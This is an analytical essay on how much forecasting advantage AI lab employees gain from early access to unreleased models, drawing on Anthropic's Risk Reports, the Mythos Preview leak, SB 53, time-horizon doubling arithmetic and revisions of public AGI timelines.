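Several readers replied that the Redwood Research post undervalued a job at a lab. One pointed out that employees can run their own experiments, which teaches them more than reading about other people's. Another wrote that people inside a lab work on an idea for years before the lab knows whether it will succeed. Many of these ideas fail, so an employee who hears of one early can't tell whether it will matter. The reader still found these ideas a much better guide than Twitter posts.

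Readers also disagreed about what the small lag of open-weight models shows. One had the impression that labs had kept many trade secrets from the public, and that far more of these passed between labs than reached open developers. This reader could not reconcile that with open models being so close. Perhaps open developers gain more from distilling closed models than the post implied, or the open models are worse than their benchmark scores suggest, or the secrets don't matter much. A second reader argued that the scores do overstate the open models, because their developers concentrate on coding and agent tasks and do less to keep test questions out of the training data. This reader admitted relying partly on a paper that was three or four years old. Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag can't settle the disagreement, because it also comes from benchmarks.

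One reader replied that character training is already fairly open, because OpenAI writes about its model spec, a document on how its models should behave, and Anthropic has written about the subject and worked on an open implementation. If that is right, the largest part of the 2.5-month estimate shrinks. But a statement of how a model should behave doesn't show how a company trained its current product to behave that way, which is what the author wanted to know.

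### What employees don't see

Companies also keep information from their own staff. Redwood Research estimated that a technical employee closes more than half of the gap between an outsider and the chief executive. If that is right, and the employee's lead over outsiders is worth 2.5 months, the chief executive's lead is worth less than five. This arithmetic is rough, because information doesn't add up evenly in months, but it suggests that an executive's forecast could draw on much more private evidence than an engineer's.

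*Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, allows the company to show employees more of its Risk Reports than it shows the public. Anthropic promises in the policy to publish these reports on the dangers of its models periodically. Under the policy's 8 July version, at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report. All staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal redactions, and the public version may leave out more.

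Even people with full access may have weak evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) judged the risk from its models automating research very low, because Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this conclusion relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, since the models had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy. Opus 4.6 was on sale by then, so a customer who used it every day could have formed a similar opinion.

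Employees rarely see rivals' models early, though gossip can make up for some of this. In the Redwood post, news about one company often came from the writer's friends at another. Companies also occasionally share a model with a competitor. Anthropic's announcement of Project Glasswing, quoted in the forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, listed Google and Microsoft among the launch partners that would use Mythos Preview for defensive security work, so some engineers at Google could use a rival's best model while the public could not.

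Inside knowledge also failed to prepare staff for two major events. According to the Redwood post, ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised everyone, including the people who had worked on it. They could test the model before launch, but not how the public would react to it. DeepSeek-V3 was much better than most people expected, and the post's author thought employees of US AI companies were among them. Those employees could learn little about a Chinese competitor from their own companies' unreleased models.

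One reader suggested that working at a lab can make such surprises more likely, because employees who are sure that only their company knows how to achieve some capability may ignore outside research on it. This is a plausible explanation for surprise at DeepSeek-V3, but the evidence that staff were surprised at all is the author's impression. A record of their earlier predictions would be much stronger evidence.

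### How knowledge gets out

Different outsiders learn about an unreleased model at different times. In the table, the delay starts on the day staff begin using the model. SB 53 is California's law on frontier AI, signed in September 2025.

| Route | Who receives the information | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Gossip | People with friends at the company | Unknown |
| Early access | Selected partners | Probably three weeks or less for Mythos Preview |
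| Press leak | Anyone | 30 days for Mythos Preview |
| System card | Anyone | 42 days for Mythos Preview |
| SB 53 summary | California officials | Up to about three months |
| Anthropic's Risk Report | Anyone, with redactions | Up to about seven months |

Gossip can be the fastest way for information to get out, but it reaches few people. The safety researchers the Redwood author knew usually told him only what their employers would approve of, but other researchers occasionally volunteered what seemed to be important secrets. He thought this gossip might stop once AI was greatly speeding up AI research, when outsiders would need it most.

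The March 2026 leak made details of Mythos available to everyone at once. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported that Anthropic's publishing software made uploaded files public unless someone changed a setting. Nearly 3,000 unpublished files were open to anyone, including a draft blog post about Mythos. In the draft, Anthropic wrote that it had finished training the model, which belonged to a new tier above Opus, and that it got "dramatically higher scores" than Opus 4.6 in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity.

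Anthropic blamed human error and called the model "a step change", but Nolan's article gave no scores, so readers could not tell how large the improvement was. On 31 March, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reported a second accident, which exposed the code of Claude Code. That code could help rivals copy the tool, but it is poor evidence of what the next model can do.

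Some partners had Mythos Preview before the first leak. In its announcement of 7 April, Anthropic said that many partners had been using the model for several weeks. If "several" means at least three, they had it by 17 March, no more than three weeks after Anthropic's staff. Engineers at those companies would therefore have had the model for at least half of the six-week lead, before the public saw any scores.

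A few contractors at outside data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to use Mythos Preview and other models beyond their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic confirmed this after an outside tip in April. The flaw had stayed open for several weeks, but there is no sign that the contractors told the public anything about the model's abilities.

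The system card gave outsiders much more information than the leak had. Anthropic also reported, as Charnock and colleagues note, that Mythos Preview had made its staff four times as productive on average. Outsiders couldn't check that figure, but they no longer had to rely on rumours about what employees thought of the model.

Anthropic published a separate assessment of the model's risks on the same day. The company removed passages it thought could help people misuse the model, along with commercially sensitive ones. It made the removed text available to its technical employees and promised it to some outside reviewers, so staff still had some information lead after publication.

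Risk Reports can be much slower. Anthropic promises one every three to six months, and each describes the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If staff start using a model the day after that date, the public may have to wait for the next report to read about it, which could be nearly seven months later.

Under the July policy, Anthropic's reports must cover an internal model only if the company has determined that the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than models in earlier reports. If Anthropic decides between reports that a model's risks go well beyond those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, but the policy sets no deadline for making that decision. Anthropic could indefinitely leave out a model that was far better at cyberattacks but posed no greater risk from misalignment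 or automated research.

The reports can also be wrong because staff missed something. The Next Web reported that Anthropic later raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low. In its first report, the company had overlooked the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers.

### Whether the February Risk Report should have covered Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave staff Mythos Preview on 24 February, the day version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect. The first Risk Report apparently came out the same day, and the most capable model it discussed was Opus 4.6. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the reports had to cover all public models, as well as any internal models that Anthropic determined could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models.

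There is a good argument that this should have included Mythos Preview. Early signs of the model's strength had already led Anthropic to hold the 24-hour review. In April, Anthropic judged the overall risk to be very low, but higher than for previous models.

But the rule depended on what Anthropic had determined when it published the report. The company later admitted that it had not been aware of the level of risk when it first deployed the model internally. That is an uncomfortable defence, but probably enough under the wording of the policy. The omission still mattered to outsiders, who were reading an assessment based on Opus 4.6 just as Anthropic's staff were starting to use a much stronger model.

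The forum post on Mythos examines two other duties in the same policy. The first was to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model posed significant additional risks. If Anthropic made that determination on 24 February, the analysis was due in late March, almost two weeks before it appeared. If Anthropic made it around 8 March or later, or never made it, the company didn't miss a deadline. The post's author called it unclear whether Anthropic had complied, mainly because the policy didn't define "significant" or say when the company had to decide.

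The second duty applied when Anthropic publicly deployed a significantly more capable model. The author argued that Anthropic had probably breached this duty, because it gave partners the model weeks before publishing the analysis. One reader replied that "public deployment" naturally means access for the general public, which never happened with Mythos Preview. Others pointed out that Anthropic's own system card cited the duty, as though the limited release counted as public deployment. The ordinary meaning of the words favours Anthropic, but its system card makes that reading harder to defend.

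Anthropic has since changed the rule in a way that would settle the February question in its favour. A Risk Report may now describe the company as it stood up to 30 days earlier, so it can leave out a model that staff received on the day of publication.

### What regulators receive

SB 53 requires companies to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months. A model that staff start using just after one summary should appear in the next, if the company considers it covered. Kwon and Casper note that the law leaves key terms such as "extensively" undefined, which gives companies some freedom to decide what internal use counts. The state has no independent way to verify the summaries, which don't have to include the underlying test results. Officials may hear about a model months before the public does, but the summaries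 are confidential, so forecasters outside government learn nothing from them.

New York's RAISE Act has similar rules on quarterly summaries. The European Union's code of practice requires a detailed report on a model when the developer puts it on the market, but by then the staff's access lead is over or nearly over. For systems that stay inside the company, the main document is a general safety framework.

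*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends a change that would get information out sooner. A company would write a risk report whenever it internally deployed a substantially more capable or riskier model, instead of waiting for a fixed date. The company would use the report to argue that the model is safe to use, and would share some of the details on insider threats only with regulators.

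Charnock and colleagues' proposal would be more useful to forecasters because it includes benchmark scores for internal models. Developers would report these scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever came first. They could first tell regulators and auditors how a new model is related to earlier ones, then tell the public after a short delay, so that rivals didn't learn of a new pretraining run too early. Charnock and colleagues think the extra testing would be manageable because developers already publish results on the two suggested benchmarks, RE-Bench for AI research and SWE-Bench Pro for software engineering. They acknowledge that the best models may soon be too good for either test to measure well.

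## What an early look can change in a timeline forecast

An employee who sees a model 2.5 months before its release has reason to change their forecast only if the model surprises them. A simple trend forecast shows how much a surprise is worth. It treats AI as transformative once its time horizon reaches a chosen target, and it assumes that the horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace:

arrival date = today + D × log2(target horizon / current horizon)

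D is the doubling time, and the logarithm is the number of doublings left. Suppose the target is 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, and the current horizon is 16 hours, METR's minimum for Claude Mythos Preview. The target is 125 times as long, which is just under seven doublings. If each doubling takes four months, AI reaches the target in about 28 months.

### What counts as a surprise

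Suppose staff receive a model 2.5 months before their company releases it, and its horizon is 24.7 hours. The formula then gives them an arrival date 25.4 months away, while outsiders using the public model's 16-hour horizon get 27.9 months. The results differ only because the staff have calculated when they will have a 2,000-hour model and the outsiders have calculated when the public will. Outsiders who trusted the trend already expected the new model, since a horizon that doubles every four months grows from 16 hours to 24.7 in 2.5 months. An outsider who knows roughly how long labs hold models back can work out both dates.

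A model above the trend makes the forecast date earlier. If its horizon is 50% longer than expected, it is log2(1.5), or 0.58, doublings ahead of the trend, and the date moves 2.3 months earlier. If its horizon is twice as long as expected, the date moves four months earlier.

Evidence of a faster trend can matter more, because it shortens every doubling that remains. If the doubling time D is 3.5 months instead of four, the arrival date is about 3.5 months earlier. But one early model is seldom enough evidence of a faster trend. If 12 models released two months apart all fall exactly on a four-month trend, adding a 13th with a horizon 50% above the trend lowers the fitted doubling time only to about 3.85 months. To lower it to 3.5, the 13th model would need a horizon about 4.5 times as long as expected.

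### Where the formula fails

Nobody knows how long a time horizon AI needs before it can replace a company's programmers. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, lowered his estimate from three years of work at an 80% success rate to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, this change moves the forecast date 6.3 months earlier, more than any of the surprises above.

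The doubling time is also uncertain, with measured values from 89 to 207 days. That range puts the 2,000-hour horizon 20 to 47 months away. An employee who is unsure which value to use won't learn much about the date from a model that is 2.3 months ahead of schedule.

A jump also has to last, because the arrival date doesn't change if one model is 50% above trend and the next is back on it. The jump must be measurable too, which is difficult above METR's 16-hour limit. If Mythos Preview's true horizon was 32 hours, the arrival date is four months closer than in the example.

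Finally, the formula leaves out labs' decisions. Anthropic's postponement of pretraining by at least six weeks could delay its future models by about that long, however good its current ones are. Staff can hear of such plans before outsiders do, and learning of a planned delay could change a forecast as much as seeing a modestly surprising model.

### How far public forecasts have moved

Another way to value a lead is to measure how far public forecasts move over a similar period. If a forecaster's median, the date by which they think arrival is 50% likely, moves by a year between January and April, then seeing April's evidence in January could have shifted their January forecast by up to a year.

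The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records how and when Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland changed their forecasts for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They now define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table lists their larger revisions from December 2024 to April 2026.

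| Forecaster | Earlier median | Later median | Interval | Change | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | December 2024: 2032 | April 2025: 2031 | 4 months | 1 year earlier | Results from the project's timelines model |
| Kokotajlo | April 2025: 2028 | August 2025: end of 2029 | 4 months | 1.5 years later | Discussion with another researcher |
| Lifland | April 2025: 2031 | July 2025: 2033 | 3 months | 2 years later | Corrections to the model, and signs that AI tools slowed some programmers |
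| Lifland | July 2025: 2033 | November 2025: 2035 | 4 months | 2 years later | Early results from a new model |
| Both | January 2026: December 2030 and January 2035 | April 2026: about 1.5 years sooner | 3 months | 1.5 years earlier | New data, new methods and a lower target |

These are large changes for three or four months, but new evidence about AI caused only part of them. Lifland's forecasts moved mostly because he and his colleagues built, corrected or replaced a forecasting model. An employee with early access to the next Claude or GPT would not have learned from it that the project's equations needed fixing.

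The table also leaves out long periods when forecasts didn't change. Kokotajlo's median stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, while OpenAI released GPT-4 and o1 and announced o3. If a forecaster already expects fast progress, even very good models can be roughly in line with the trend.

The April 2026 revision drew on the most new data. It included forecasts for an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project did not say how much each reason contributed to these changes, but we can sort the reasons by whether an early look could have supplied them.

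METR changed its method by switching to a new set of tasks, which produced a faster trend than the old set. Partly because of this, the forecasters shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. They also cited new models staying on the fast trend and their own further analysis of the existing data. In the simple formula, cutting D from 5.5 months to four shortens the forecast by 1.5 months for each remaining doubling, or about ten months over seven doublings.

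The new data came from Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6. Google and OpenAI had released the first two before the project published its previous forecast on 31 December 2025, so outsiders could already use them and were waiting only for METR's measurements. Opus 4.6 was still unreleased. An Anthropic employee who tried it in January and reacted as Kokotajlo did could have lowered the target horizon weeks before he could, and so moved the predicted date about six months earlier. That shift, about a third of the total revision, is probably a fair estimate of what early access was worth in this case.

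Kokotajlo's median also shows that getting evidence early doesn't guarantee a better forecast. It moved from 2028 to December 2030 in nine months, then moved earlier again, to about mid-2029. Someone who got the evidence for slower progress early would have pushed their date back sooner, then reversed much of the change a few months later.

### When a short lead matters

An early look at a model helps a forecaster most when the model is well off the existing trend. Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of Anthropic's old trend, and staff had it six weeks before outsiders got its scores on 7 April 2026. The AI Futures Project published its forecast on 2 April, five days before those scores were available. If Mythos Preview had permanently raised Anthropic's trend, and Anthropic was setting the pace for the industry, staff had grounds to forecast an arrival date about five months earlier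 than they could have calculated from public scores.

GPT-4 probably surprised outsiders even more. Lifland's median for AGI moved from about 2050 in July 2022 to 2038 by January 2024. He no longer remembers exactly why, but thinks it was probably partly because progress, including GPT-4, was faster than he had expected. If he had been able to test GPT-4 when its pretraining ended in August 2022, seven months before the public saw it, he might have cut several years from his forecast then. An early look at a model can be worth more to forecasters who expect less of it.

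Staff can also see a change in slope before outsiders do, as when Anthropic's staff could tell from internal models that Mythos Preview was not a single jump. If the whole industry sped up by METR's estimate of 1.9 times, and time horizons grew faster by the same factor, the seven doublings would take 14.7 months instead of 27.9. An outsider who believed in the single jump would have put the date more than a year too late. But an outsider who used Anthropic's published figure of 1.7 would have been off by less than two months, so the private data were worth far less to anyone who read the company's system cards closely.

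Staff may have their longest lead on bad news, because a failed training run can leave outsiders with nothing to examine, whereas a successful model eventually becomes a product. Outsiders notice only that a release is late, which could also result from safety work or a shortage of chips. When Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, he suspected that "events like the pretraining slowdown" had influenced him. Employees who watched the disappointing runs would have had that evidence before he did.

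A failure that stalls progress for four months moves the date back by four months in the simple formula, but it can also make the forecast less certain. When a reader asked whether another year of data should narrow the range of likely dates, a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog said it should, on average. But the range could widen if progress looked slow, because the remaining probability would be spread over more years.

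The same lead also becomes more valuable as the date gets closer. An advantage of 2.5 months is 9% of the time left to prepare if transformative AI is 28 months away, and more than 40% if it is six months away. The 2.5-month estimate of an insider's advantage comes from Buck and Anders's Redwood Research post, *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* They add that once AI progress accelerates, being two months behind could make much of an outsider's research irrelevant. The public might also find out too late to influence companies' irreversible decisions.

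### Disagreements too large for the lead to explain

Insiders and outsiders often differ by years. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance that Anthropic's prediction would come true at around 6%. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written in autumn 2025, gave a median of about the start of 2032 for AI that fully automates research engineering at the leading company. That is five years later than Anthropic's date of early 2027, for a milestone that is arguably easier than the "powerful AI" Anthropic expected.

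Five years is 15 doublings at four months each. For a single early look to justify that difference, Anthropic's staff would have to have seen a model with a horizon about 33,000 times as long as the trend predicted. Different published doubling times cannot explain the gap either. Stretching the same number of doublings from 28 months to 88 would make each one take more than a year, far longer than METR has measured. An outsider with a date in the 2030s must expect the trend to slow, or doubt that success on METR's tasks will translate into automated research.

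People with the same evidence can disagree almost as much. In January 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland worked on the same project, used the same model and knew the same public data, but their medians for AGI were four years apart. After the April revision, their medians for the Automated Coder were still about two years apart. Much of that gap must come from how they interpret the evidence.

Dario Amodei's own account of his forecasts supports the same conclusion. At an event in March 2025, he said he expected models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields in another two, three or perhaps four years. He based this on the trends that had correctly predicted progress since 2019, and was 70% or 80% confident, according to the transcript in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025).

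In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview published in early 2026, Patel asked Amodei what he was seeing that made AI of this kind seem one year away rather than ten. Amodei replied that he had first thought rapid progress a 50/50 possibility in 2019 and was now 90% confident that it would produce a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He was even more confident about coding, because software can check whether code works. He didn't describe an unreleased model, but he could hardly have revealed one on a podcast, so this is little evidence that such models didn't affect his forecast. However, he also said that he still held a hypothesis he had written down in 2017, and seeing models a few months early can't explain a view that old.

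Field and colleagues found a similar divide among the researchers they interviewed. Most of those at frontier labs saw a clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvement, while academics more often thought it would require conceptual breakthroughs. Seeing a test score three months early would not settle this disagreement, which was largely about whether AI could come up with important research ideas. One PhD student argued that even experts often can't recognize such ideas in advance, which makes it hard to train a model to produce them.

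The participants gave several explanations for the divide. One former lab researcher said people inside the labs had repeatedly watched models overcome supposed limits. This is evidence, but it covers years of progress, most of which outsiders could have watched a few months later. Others said academics risk being mocked or losing funding if they discuss an intelligence explosion, and that labs have a financial incentive to exaggerate. Labs also attract "deep believers" from academia, so many employees may have had short timelines before they saw any private model.

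Colleagues can influence a forecast too. In mid-2024 Lifland moved his median from 2038 to 2035, and he thought this was partly because he had been spending time with people who had shorter timelines, as lab employees do every working day.

Some private knowledge could still justify staff forecasts that differ from outsiders' by more than the lead. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic was seeing steady gains from reinforcement learning on a wide variety of tasks, though Patel noted that reinforcement learning had no publicly known scaling law. Staff who can see the data behind those gains may have good reason to expect the trend to continue for longer than outsiders do.

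Labs also have evidence on whether AI can choose a research direction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test on 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unproductive detour. Each model was given only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which was also given the outcome of the session, compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. Opus 4.5's suggestion was rated better in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been good, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time. This is weak evidence of good research judgement, but it bears on the main point of disagreement more directly than a coding score does. Anthropic published the results a few months after the sessions took place, so its staff had even this evidence at most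 a few months before the public did.

Kokotajlo's move to OpenAI in 2022 is the most interesting evidence that inside knowledge can change a forecast by years. His median was 2029 early that year and 2027 by December, and OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in between. But the release of ChatGPT in November and joining a company full of people who expected rapid progress could also have changed his forecast. His record gives no specific reason for the change, so we can't tell how much of it was due to GPT-4.

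The AI Futures Project gives insiders' forecasts some weight, but not much. In April it reported that some company researchers it respected expected automated AI research sooner than it did and were "doubling down" in public and in private. But many other researchers had longer timelines. The insiders' confidence is still useful, because if nobody at the AI companies thought an Automated Coder was possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to think it wouldn't happen.

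### Short-range forecasts by insiders

If early access gives insiders an advantage, it should be clearest in forecasts for the next few months, because insiders may already have the models that will be released in that time.

On 20 January 2025, Sam Altman denied rumours that OpenAI had secretly built AGI. "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it," he wrote (Fortune, 2025). He promised "very cool stuff" but asked people to cut their expectations by a factor of 100. He was right about the next month. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in late February and o3 on 16 April, and called neither of them AGI.

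The forecast was so easy that it barely tested anyone. If we score forecasts in bits, a forecaster beats a rival by one bit when they gave the actual outcome twice the probability that the rival did. An outsider who was 98% sure that OpenAI would not deploy AGI in February would have scored only 0.03 bits below Altman, who was certain.

Altman's post was more useful as a correction to what other insiders seemed to be saying. Cyber Daily quoted the writer Gwern Branwen, who had heard that several OpenAI employees were telling friends they were "jazzed & spooked" by recent progress. Branwen thought the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 might be the reason. If so, outsiders already had much of the same evidence, because OpenAI had published o3's scores a month earlier. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman tells followers to "chill and cut expectations 100x"* (2025) reports that an OpenAI expert on reasoning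 models had also complained of "lots of vague AI hype" a day before Altman's post. So staff at the same company, with access to similar models, were giving outsiders opposite impressions.

Amodei made two short-range forecasts at the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025. In the first, he said Anthropic's models were approaching ASL-3, the level at which a model could help an unskilled person make a biological or chemical weapon, and might reach it that year. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Amodei was broadly right, and his staff may well have had an early version of Opus 4 in March. But he had said only that the models might reach ASL-3, and Anthropic had already warned publicly that its previous model was getting close.

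His second, bolder forecast was that within three to six months "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that in 12 months it might be writing essentially all of it. The six months ended on 10 September 2025. He didn't say whose code he meant.

If he meant all code worldwide, he was wrong by a wide margin. After six months, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI wrote 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's estimate is poor evidence, but later data also suggest that 90% was far off. Amplifying (2026) sampled 1,990 public changes proposed on GitHub, a code-sharing site, from about 1 December 2026, nearly 15 months after the deadline, and found that 17.8% carried a visible sign of an AI agent. The true share was higher, because some AI-written code carries no such sign.

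Amodei later defended a narrower reading. In autumn 2025 he called the forecast "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with, then added that this applied to many teams, "not uniformly". About seven months after the forecast, a writer at Redwood Research examined the claim using public statements and private conversations with employees. He thought AI wrote around 90% of merged code (code added to a shared codebase) on a minority of teams, and about 50% across the whole company. The company-wide share was probably closer to 90% if he also counted scripts that are run once and thrown away.

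Anthropic later gave an official figure of more than 80% of merged code in May 2026, about eight months after the deadline. The company considers this conservative, because it can't identify everything Claude wrote and other tools automatically generated some of the rest. On a fairer count, AI might have passed 90% by then, but probably not by September 2025 if Redwood Research's estimate is right.

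Amodei was still right that a big change was coming. Before Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code. A forecaster who expected that share to stay in single digits would have been much further off than he was. His timing was off by more than the lead that staff usually have on a new model.

Early access may have helped him foresee what the models could do, but the share of code they write also depends on how quickly engineers adopt them and how much checking the code needs. At the same event, he said that nobody truly knows what a model is capable of until a million people have it.

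The author at Redwood Research, who had no access to Anthropic's unreleased models, had expected the forecast to fail. He read Amodei as giving it about a 65% chance of coming true within six months, and so a 35% chance of failing. He estimated that his own prediction would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit, which would have required giving failure a probability of just over 70%.
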